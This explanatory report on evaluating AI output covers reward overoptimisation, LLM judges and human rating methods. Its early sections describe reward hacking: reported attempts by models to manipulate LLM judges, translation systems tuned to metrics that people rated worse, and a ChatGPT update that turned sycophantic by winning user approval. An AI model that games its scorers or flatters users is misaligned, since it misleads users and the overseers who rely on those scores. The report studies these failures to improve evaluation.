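No person rated anything in the experiment, which is an obvious weakness. The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that people would have noticed. The experiment also leaves out the mistakes of human raters, who sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* has since reported attempts to manipulate LLM judges during training.

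### How far more labels help

More human labels make a proxy more accurate, which should allow stronger tuning before quality falls. Gao and colleagues saw this effect but found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

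σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of pairwise comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, further tuning cannot raise the ceiling and may do harm.

The ceiling rises very slowly as M grows, because M is inside both a logarithm and a square root. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%.

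Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n selection from up to 8,192 answers. The best gain grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of its growth is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57% for that proxy. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

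The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores. A developer who has only the proxy score sees it keep rising and cannot tell where quality began to fall. In practice, finding that point takes new human labels.

### The WMT25 rankings

In 2025 WMT ranked the entries to its main machine translation contest twice, first with automatic scores and then with human raters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gave the automatic results and warned that some entrants had tuned their systems to the same metrics. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave the human results in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

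For most languages, the automatic ranking averaged the scores of two LLM judges given the same prompt (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi). The organisers rescaled the average so that the best system received 1 and the worst received the number of systems in the contest.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. But human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro overall and placed it in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. The table compares the two models on translation from English. Lower automatic scores are better, and human scores run from 0 to 100.

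| Into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human | Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had rewarded it for high scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from DeepSeek V3 with a GEMBA prompt. The organisers' LLM judges used prompts from the same family. Several other systems also did worse when people rated them, and at least some had used metrics in training or to choose between candidate translations.

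People ranked the tuned Shy-hunyuan-MT best for ten language pairs in the category for open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. This fits the earlier part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found, where quality improves but the score improves more. But nobody rated the same model without the metric training, so the training's effect on quality is unknown.

The collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably has another cause as well. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that metrics without information about the target language are likely to miss. The average also hid a disagreement between metrics that could have served as a warning. Both LLM judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT on this pair (GPT-4.1 gave them 84.5 and 75.0), but all three learned metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT strongly enough to put it first on average.

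Command A was entered in the contest in its ordinary form and in an adapted version, CommandA-WMT, and people rated both on eight language pairs. The adapted version ranked higher on all eight pairs by automatic metrics, but on only six by human ratings. People rated it slightly lower than the ordinary model on Czech to German, and far lower on Egyptian Arabic, where it scored 34.6 against 74.0. Adapting a model for a contest can change many things, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning to metrics. It does show that automatic scores can agree with human ratings on most language pairs and still fail to reflect a large drop in quality on another.

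The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate. They could afford about 18 per language pair, so they took the eight highest-ranked small open systems and filled the remaining places with the highest-ranked of the others. For systems that weren't chosen, the automatic rank became the official result. If the metrics underrated a good system badly enough, it received no human ratings that could correct the mistake.

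### After WMT25

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) also used the human scores from 2025 to test the metrics themselves. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, they compared several scorers' rankings of eight WMT25 translations of each source text with the human ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, where 0 is chance. The best older metric, a 2023 version of CometKiwi, reached 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations in pairs, reached 0.21 to 0.23 for Chinese and about 0.30 for Russian.

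Tuning to metrics may explain part of the older metrics' failure, but other causes are plausible. The organisers had used similar metrics to choose the systems, which removed many of the clearly bad translations and left the harder comparisons. The texts were whole paragraphs, whereas researchers have mostly tested these metrics on sentences. The human scores were also noisy. When Kocmi and colleagues had all the raters for a language score the same texts, the correlation between two raters averaged 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, but noise cannot explain why the newer judges did so much better on the same labels.

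*North Small Translate* (2026), from Cohere, also reports that the older metrics XCOMET and MetricX no longer track human evaluation well, and it uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. A stronger judge may well be the right replacement, but developers needed human labels to show that the old metrics had failed and that the new judges were better.

Newer judges are now subject to the same pressure. For its WMT26 entry, the UvA team had two models write eight versions of each translation and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the best one. If many teams do this, Gemini 3.5 Flash will become less useful for ranking their systems, as the metrics did.

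For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every entry and dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. Its rules exempted only obviously broken systems and, if there were too many entries, the weakest large or closed ones. The published findings, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, describe the method as "contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". According to *In the Blind* (2026), the released data covers 48 systems in 23 rating campaigns, with 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors. In 2025, the 14 language pairs rated by error span annotation produced about 106,000 annotations. WMT therefore seems to have covered more languages and every system without much more rating, although the two counts may define an item differently.

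*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that scored the 2026 translations without references. Machine translations that a person had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may give higher scores to wording that stays close to the source, as machine translation tends to. The paper concludes that only human judgements can settle which explanation is right.

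### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Overoptimisation can also affect scores that come from people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed its checks.

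The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the automatic evaluations and an A/B test both gave good results. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model at length, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the evaluations required for release measured. OpenAI trusted the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

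The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the test. The ratings came from real people, but they recorded whether a user liked an answer at that moment, not whether the answer was good for them. Gao and colleagues could not study this kind of error with a gold model.

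A single case is not enough to establish how often expert unease is right. OpenAI does not report how many harmless updates also felt off to some tester, so outsiders cannot calculate the false alarm rate. Still, a few more days of testing would have been a minor burden compared with a public withdrawal. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems on qualitative evidence alone, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release.

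### When to collect new labels

A team that tunes its models to an automatic score should collect new human labels for each generation of models. Old labels show how well the score reflected older models' mistakes, and tuning removes those mistakes first. Raters should label the outputs that users will receive, after any best-of-n selection, without seeing the automatic scores.

New labels can also improve training. Gao and colleagues considered dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new proxy on new labels before each. Under simplifying assumptions, this raises the final gold score by βd log k, so going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. New labels do not remove the part of the problem that comes from random error, as in the example with 16 answers.

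The judge used for evaluation should have no part in training or in choosing outputs. A different version of the same metric is not separate enough, as the case of Shy-hunyuan-MT suggests, and neither is a new model with the old judge's prompt. Averaging several metrics is of limited help because learned metrics tend to make similar errors. A team can still use a good judge to select outputs if it measures the result with something else. It should also set aside some human labels and never use them to train a model or adjust a judge's prompt.

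Some signs call for new labels before the next generation is due:

- The automatic score keeps rising, but a small sample rated by people shows no improvement.
- Scorers of different kinds start to disagree about which system is better, as the LLM judges and learned metrics did on Egyptian Arabic.
- Outputs change in a way that the earlier labels did not cover, for example by becoming much longer or by moving into a new language or subject.
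- The judge can no longer separate the candidates. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced ties in more than half of its comparisons, mostly because it changed its verdict when the order changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 10 to 14%.
- Experienced testers say that something is wrong, even if they cannot name it and every measured result is good.

When one of these signs appears, the team should have people rate a random sample of recent outputs to check whether the score is still right on average. They should also read some of the highest-scoring outputs, where any error in the score the system has learned to exploit is most likely to appear.

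## Testing whether an automatic judge can replace people

### The case for replacement

An LLM judge is faster and far cheaper than a human rater. It does not tire or drift from the guidelines over the day, and many judges return the same score every time they are given the same output. If its scores are also as accurate as a rater's, there is little reason to keep paying the rater.

Some of the best evidence that automatic judges can replace people comes from translation. Most studies that compare metrics with human judgements do not check how closely another person would have matched those judgements. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked human evaluators alongside metrics, and the best metrics often ranked level with the people or higher. This result holds for a fixed set of translations. A metric can still become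 unreliable when developers tune their systems to it, as happened at WMT25.

Automatic graders have also come close to experts on professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared the finished work without knowing who or what had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours of expert time, so OpenAI trained a model to compare work the way the experts did. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

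Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute. Because of its limitations, they do not offer automatic grades for all 220 tasks. A five-point gap in agreement also does not show whether the grader's mistakes affect all models equally or favour some of them.

Whether an automatic judge can replace people also depends on the kind of human study it would replace. Reiter (2024), in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, prefers whichever evaluation better predicts what real users would think of the text. By that standard, he expects LLMs to replace most studies in which crowdworkers or students rate texts on a scale. Many of these studies are badly designed or carelessly run, and their raters seldom resemble the people who will use the system.

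Reiter thinks LLMs can take over only part of the work of experts who mark errors in a text, because experts first have to work out which errors to look for. He sees no substitute for measuring a system's effect on its users. His group ran a randomised trial of a program that wrote material to help people stop smoking, and found that the program did not work. A judge that only read the material could not have measured whether anyone stopped smoking. Judges have improved since 2024 and can probably do more of the error marking now, but they still cannot measure a system's effect on users by reading its output.

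### Drawing and labeling the sample

To test whether its judge is good enough for its task, a team starts with a random sample of the outputs the judge will score in practice. Outputs picked because they looked interesting will not show how often the judge is wrong on ordinary ones. If the team will use the judge to compare two versions of a system, it should sample each version separately.

Several people then label every output in the sample independently, without seeing the judge's scores. Three is a sensible minimum, because with two raters the comparison only shows which of them the judge resembles more, not how well it matches a wider group.

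The team needs to test the judge on labeled outputs that it did not use to adjust the judge's prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) counts even informal changes as adjustment, such as rewording the rubric after reading a few disagreements. The safest method is to split the labeled outputs at random before anyone looks at them.

Skipping this step can substantially overstate how often a judge agrees with the raters. In a hypothetical example, suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 outputs, each prompt would agree with the raters 80% of the time in the long run, and the prompts err independently. The best of the 20 will typically appear to agree about 90% of the time. Real prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so the exaggeration will usually be smaller.

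Once the team has settled on a model, prompt and rubric, it runs the judge on the sample and compares the labels.

### The alternative annotator test

Because raters also disagree with each other, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with each rater in turn. Their test has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each output, calculate how well that rater's label matches the labels of the remaining raters, and how well the judge's label matches them. For categories, the match is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the typical distance from their scores.
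2. Give each output a value d, which is 1 if the rater matched the others better, −1 if the judge did, and 0 if they tied. The average of d, written d̄, is the rater's lead over the judge.
3. Test whether this lead is smaller than an allowance ε, which reflects the judge's lower cost. The statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n), where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of outputs. If t is far enough below zero, the judge wins against that rater.
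4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. Calculate the share of raters the judge has beaten. It passes if the share is at least one half.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. An allowance of 0.2 means that a judge can pass even if it loses to the rater on up to 20 more outputs in every 100 than it wins, less a margin for sampling error.

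In an invented example, three people label 100 outputs. When one rater is left out, the judge matches the other two better on 18 outputs, the rater matches them better on 22, and they tie on 60. The rater's lead is 0.04 and s is about 0.63. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.2, which gives a t of −2.5, but not with an allowance of 0.1, which gives a t of −0.9.

The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset once ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A team should choose the value before it sees any results. The larger allowance for experts is debatable, because their labels cost more, which makes a cheap judge more attractive, but mistakes in their fields can be more serious. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the team can justify them, and suggest requiring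 more than half of the wins where the stakes are high.

The test needs at least 30 outputs for the t statistic to be valid, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. With an allowance of 0.1, good judges typically needed 100 to 150 outputs. A judge that fails on a small sample may be worse than the raters, or the sample may have been too small to show that the judge is good enough.

### How often judges pass

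Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the results for prompts with instructions but no examples. Two of the models could not process images.

| Task | Raters | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
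| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| How articles frame climate change | 4 trained raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 trained raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support that LLMs gave queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
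| Comparing two conversations with LLMs (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of machine-written summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

Judges passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. They did worst on the last three tasks, which are the closest to evaluating a language model. They passed in only 2 of the 18 combinations there, even though those tasks had the largest allowance. Adding four labeled examples to the prompt allowed two models to pass on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset where no judge passed.

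A single verdict for a whole dataset can be misleading. On the skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. In SummEval, the experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B passed on that criterion because it also gave the top score most of the time, although the correlation between its scores and the experts' over the whole dataset was only 0.12. A team should therefore test each criterion separately and, where one label dominates, give the rarer labels more weight.

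Newer models pass more difficult tasks, but far from all of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to datasets in which different people label different outputs. It repeatedly draws a random set of outputs with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures the change in agreement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and works for any number of raters. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the original disagreement. For example, if people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay above 0.56 when the judge replaces a person.

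Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The number rises to 95 if each judge uses whichever prompting method worked best on each dataset. Counted this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The lower total of 71 is the safer guide, because choosing the best method after seeing the results amounts to tuning on the test sample.

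In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the judge on the panel than with people alone. For those tasks, the judge was probably a better choice than another rater from the same pool. But no judge passed with the standard prompt on a dataset about loneliness. Agreement on its labels was 0.90 among people and fell to 0.61 with even the best judge on the panel. The result depended more on the task than on the model or the prompt, so a judge's success on one task is weak evidence about another. About 100 outputs were usually enough for a good judge to pass.

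### A false difference between two equal versions

These tests check whether a judge can stand in for a typical rater, but a team choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know whether the judge treats both versions alike.

Suppose versions A and B are equally good, and each produces 1,000 outputs, of which 70% are good. All numbers in this example are invented. The judge passes 90% of the good outputs from each version, but it passes more of B's bad outputs than A's, perhaps because B's mistakes are worded more confidently.

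| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 700 | 700 |
| Good outputs that the judge passes | 630 | 630 |
| Bad outputs | 300 | 300 |
| Bad outputs that the judge passes | 60 | 120 |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 69% | 75% |

The usual test for a difference between two percentages divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (0.75 − 0.69) / √(2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) ≈ 3

If the judge treated both versions alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. The team would wrongly report that B is significantly better.

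The judge's agreement figures do not reveal this problem. The judge correctly labels 870 of A's outputs and 810 of B's, which is 84% of the total. Kappa is 0.61, which researchers commonly call "substantial agreement". If the raters also mislabel about 16% of outputs, the judge will agree with them about as well as they agree with each other, and it could pass the alternative annotator test. The raters' mistakes would distort the comparison between A and B less, provided they were equally frequent on both versions.

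Scoring more outputs makes the problem worse. With 100 outputs from each version, this judge would produce a false significant difference in about 16% of studies, instead of the 5% the test is supposed to allow. With 1,000 outputs, the rate is about 85%, and with 10,000, a false result is almost certain. Kappa would be about the same in all three cases.

A team could discover the bias by comparing the judge's mistakes on A with its mistakes on B, but a typical validation sample is too small. A sample of 50 outputs per version would include about 15 bad ones for each. The judge would pass about three of A's bad outputs and six of B's, a difference that could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, people would need to label about 270 outputs from each version.

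### False positives at high agreement

Arawjo simulated many comparisons between equally good systems, using judges with various biases and amounts of random error. For each judge, he recorded how well it agreed with people and how often a standard statistical test on its scores found a difference that did not exist.

For many measures of agreement, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was high. On ratings from 1 to 5, it peaked when weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.80 and 0.90. Researchers often call that range "almost perfect". The rate returned to the intended 5% only when weighted kappa was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with Pearson's correlation. Ordinary kappa on pass-or-fail labels was more trustworthy, since higher values did mean fewer false positives, but the rate could still be about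 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

The likely reason is that random error makes bias harder to detect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge overrates one of two equal versions by 3 points, that true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each version supplies 100 outputs. If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 20 points, its scores correlate with true quality at about 0.45, and the bias produces a significant difference in about 16% of studies. If the random error is only 2 points, the correlation is about 0.97 and the rate is about 55%. The judge with less random error is much better at scoring single outputs, but its bias is easier to detect in the averages. Weighted kappa can be almost 1 only if the bias is small, which would explain why the risk finally falls.

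Arawjo built the biases into these judges. Simulated judges without a bias kept the false-positive rate at 5% regardless of their level of agreement, so the simulations cannot show how many published comparisons are wrong. But a team that knows only its judge's level of agreement cannot tell whether the judge is biased.

Arawjo also shows how a careful researcher could publish a false finding. He took 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters' average scores for the four topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15 out of 5, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). He then had six LLM judges from different providers score the essays, using prompts that included examples from essays outside the study, and averaged their scores. For 30 random essays on each topic, the weighted kappa between these averages and the human scores was 0.66.

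The judges met the usual standards for being trusted, and their scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), with three of the six pairs of topics differing significantly. But when Arawjo used the human labels to correct the scores statistically, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). The judges had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated essays about distance learning by 0.06, and averaging six judges had not removed these errors.

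Having people label other essays would not have raised suspicion, since the median kappa over 300 random draws was 0.63. Arawjo chose these topics because their true averages were close, and the judges were mostly small or older models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The case therefore shows that the usual precautions can fail, but not how often.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another demonstration, with simulated data, Arawjo gave a judge a preference for long answers and compared an assistant with a version that wrote more plainly and briefly. The new version was better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored the two almost equally. Its agreement with people was 0.83.

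### Averages that hide disagreement

Both judges that Tiwari tested gave consistent scores that were wrong. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain those errors, because the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average.

When raters disagree, a single figure for the whole sample can make a judge look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that when people disagree about many items, a judge's labels can match the human majority at least as well as people match each other. As the share of items with consistent human labels grows, the judge falls well below the level of agreement between people.

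An invented example shows how this can happen. Three raters label 100 outputs as good or bad, agreeing unanimously on some and splitting two to one on the rest. The judge matches 80% of the unanimous labels and guesses at random on the split ones. When the raters split, only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees, but a random guess still matches the majority half the time.

| | 80 split, 20 unanimous | 20 split, 80 unanimous |
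|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree with each other | 47% | 87% |
| Judge agrees with the majority | 56% | 74% |

In the first column, the judge seems better than the people, even though it labels most of the outputs at random and gets a fifth of the clear cases wrong. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for outputs on which people agree and those on which they disagree. Raters agree perfectly on unanimous outputs by definition, so a fair comparison also needs a rater whose labels were not used to sort the outputs.

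Calderon and colleagues warn that an automatic judge may pass a replacement test because the human raters are poor, so they ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge that labeled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

A pooled result can also hide a judge's failure to match a particular group of raters. On a dataset about conversation safety, Omar and colleagues found that four judges passed when compared with all the raters together, but three of the four failed when compared with the Latinx raters alone.

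### Judges that may be better than the raters

Every test described so far treats human labels as the standard. The tests therefore penalise a judge for flagging an error that the raters missed, and they cannot detect a mistake that the judge and the raters both make, such as accepting a fluent but false claim. For this reason, Proietti and colleagues ask whether researchers can still reliably measure progress in translation metrics. Once metrics match human evaluators, a higher score may mean that a metric assesses translations better, or only that it reproduces the raters' habits more closely.

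One solution is to use outputs whose correct labels are already known. Omar and colleagues could do this for one of their datasets, in which people had sorted photographs into ten categories. The average rater was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement with people was a good guide to accuracy here, but it may be a worse one in specialist work, where a group of raters can more easily miss the same error.

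If a team has no verified answers but has one expert whose labels it trusts most, Calderon and colleagues suggest having that expert label a small sample, then testing whether the judge or the cheaper raters match the expert more closely. If the judge does, it can replace the cheaper raters, but this does not show that it can replace the expert. To support a claim that a judge is better than people, Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing both with verified answers and setting the allowance for cost to zero.

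## Designing the rating task

A rating task should be designed around the decision it will inform. A team choosing between two versions of an assistant can show raters both answers to the same request and ask which is better. The team cannot learn from that comparison whether either version is good enough to release, because the better of two answers may still be bad.

| Decision | Suitable task | What the task leaves out |
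|---|---|---|
| Which of two versions to release | Pairwise comparison | Whether either version is good enough |
| Whether a version is good enough | Rating on a scale with described points | Where the faults are |
| What to repair | Error marking | Whether the errors stop people getting what they need |
| Whether each new version meets experts' requirements | Written criteria, checked one by one | Faults that no criterion mentions |
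| Whether the system helps people | Measuring whether people complete a real task | Which part of the output helped or misled them |

Raters also need enough context to judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the odds of physicians disagreeing about a chatbot's answer to a health question were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context as when it was clear. Genuine medical uncertainty did not raise the odds. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it will not make raters agree. But showing them the whole conversation adds little to the cost of the evaluation.

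### Scores and marked errors

The quickest task is to give each output a single score. In direct assessment, which WMT adopted in 2017, a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. One rater may give 70 to a translation that another gives 85, so a reliable average takes many ratings. The score also doesn't show what was wrong with the translation, and it may depend too much on style. In one WMT23 comparison, raters using direct assessment put a professional human translation in the second group of systems, while experts who marked individual errors put it first.

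Those experts used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater highlights each error, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades it as minor or major. A formula then turns the marks into a score:

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

MQM shows developers what kinds of mistakes a system makes, but it is slow and needs trained raters. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that it can cost up to ten times as much per segment (a sentence or paragraph) as a plain score. MQM's scoring formula also penalises length. A text with two major errors scores −10, and the same text pasted in twice scores −20, although the translation is no worse.

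Even trained raters miss many errors. In a Google experiment reported in *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed their own earlier MQM marks. They added 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German, and deleted only about a tenth of their original marks.

Error span annotation (ESA) drops MQM's error categories and replaces its formula with an overall score from 0 to 100, which raters give while they can still see the errors they marked. Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA and MQM on the same English–German translations. The typical rater needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Both methods put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, independent MQM evaluation, although the ESA raters had no special training in error classification.

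The researchers also replaced part of some translations with nonsense. ESA raters highlighted the nonsense 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters. But ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM. ESA is therefore better suited to ranking systems than to listing all their faults.

### Judging outputs side by side

Two translations of the same text often share an error, and a rater who sees them separately may mark it in one and overlook it in the other. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Professional translators judged the same news translations using ordinary MQM, MQM on two translations side by side, and a choice of the better of the two.

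With ordinary MQM, raters marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. When they saw two translations side by side, those figures rose to 68% and 79%. Simply choosing between the two translations cost about a third less than MQM but was worse at detecting subtle differences. It also hardly improved agreement between raters, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for both language pairs, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 for ordinary MQM.

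Pairwise choices become harder to interpret when there are many systems. A system compared mostly with strong opponents will lose more often than an equally good one compared with weak opponents, so the organisers need either a balanced schedule or a statistical model to correct for the difference in opponents. Contrastive ESA avoids this problem by showing raters several outputs together and asking them to score each one separately.

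In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the method on English–Japanese translations from WMT25. Professional translators judged ten translations of each of 38 documents, nine by machines and one by a person. For each document, a rater saw one to four translations at a time until they had judged them all. Raters marked errors, scored every segment from 0 to 100, and could change earlier answers. The researchers repeated the evaluation with different raters and included some translations twice to check whether raters agreed with themselves.

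| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two raters | Average difference when a rater repeated a score | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which took 31% less time per segment than showing one. Raters saved time on news texts and narrated videos, but not on screenshots of social media posts, where three translations took as long per segment as one. Raters said they could handle between two and four translations at once.

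The evidence for better quality is weaker. Raters differed by 15% less with three translations on screen, but the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also shrank, from 22.4 points to 18.7, so raters may have used less of the scale. The average Kendall's tau between rankings based on part of the data and the full ranking rose only from 0.802 to 0.813. Raters also marked fewer errors per segment, so a team that wants a thorough list of faults may get a less complete one from the faster method.

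A separate, smaller trial tested clearer instructions with only one translation on screen. The standard ESA scale had descriptions at four levels, from broken to perfect. The new scale used steps of five points and was divided into five bands, each with a description of how much repair a translation needed. A translation in the top band needs little or no proofreading, one in the middle needs substantial revision, and one at the bottom needs translating again. Raters also worked through a more detailed tutorial.

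These changes reduced the average difference between raters from 15.9 points to 13.4, and raters marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8. The time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds, and the rankings did not become more stable. The trial changed the instructions, scale and tutorial together, so it cannot show which helped. Raters preferred the described scale, giving it 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the old one.

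Showing outputs together could also introduce bias, because a good translation might make an ordinary one beside it look bad. Zouhar and colleagues checked for this by comparing the scores that the same translation received when shown beside different translations. Stronger neighbours lowered its score by about half a point on average, and by at most 1.4 points in any comparison. Similar neighbours and position on the screen had almost no consistent effect. Half a point could still matter, since the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart. The researchers therefore mixed systems at random, so that no system always appeared beside the strongest ones.

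### Criteria that a judge can apply

In the tasks above, people read every output. Experts can instead write down once what a good answer must contain, and an LLM judge can check every later answer against those criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses this method for medical advice, as FrontierCode does for software.

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote an average of about 11 criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion points, positive for something the answer should do and negative for a mistake. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the total positive points possible.

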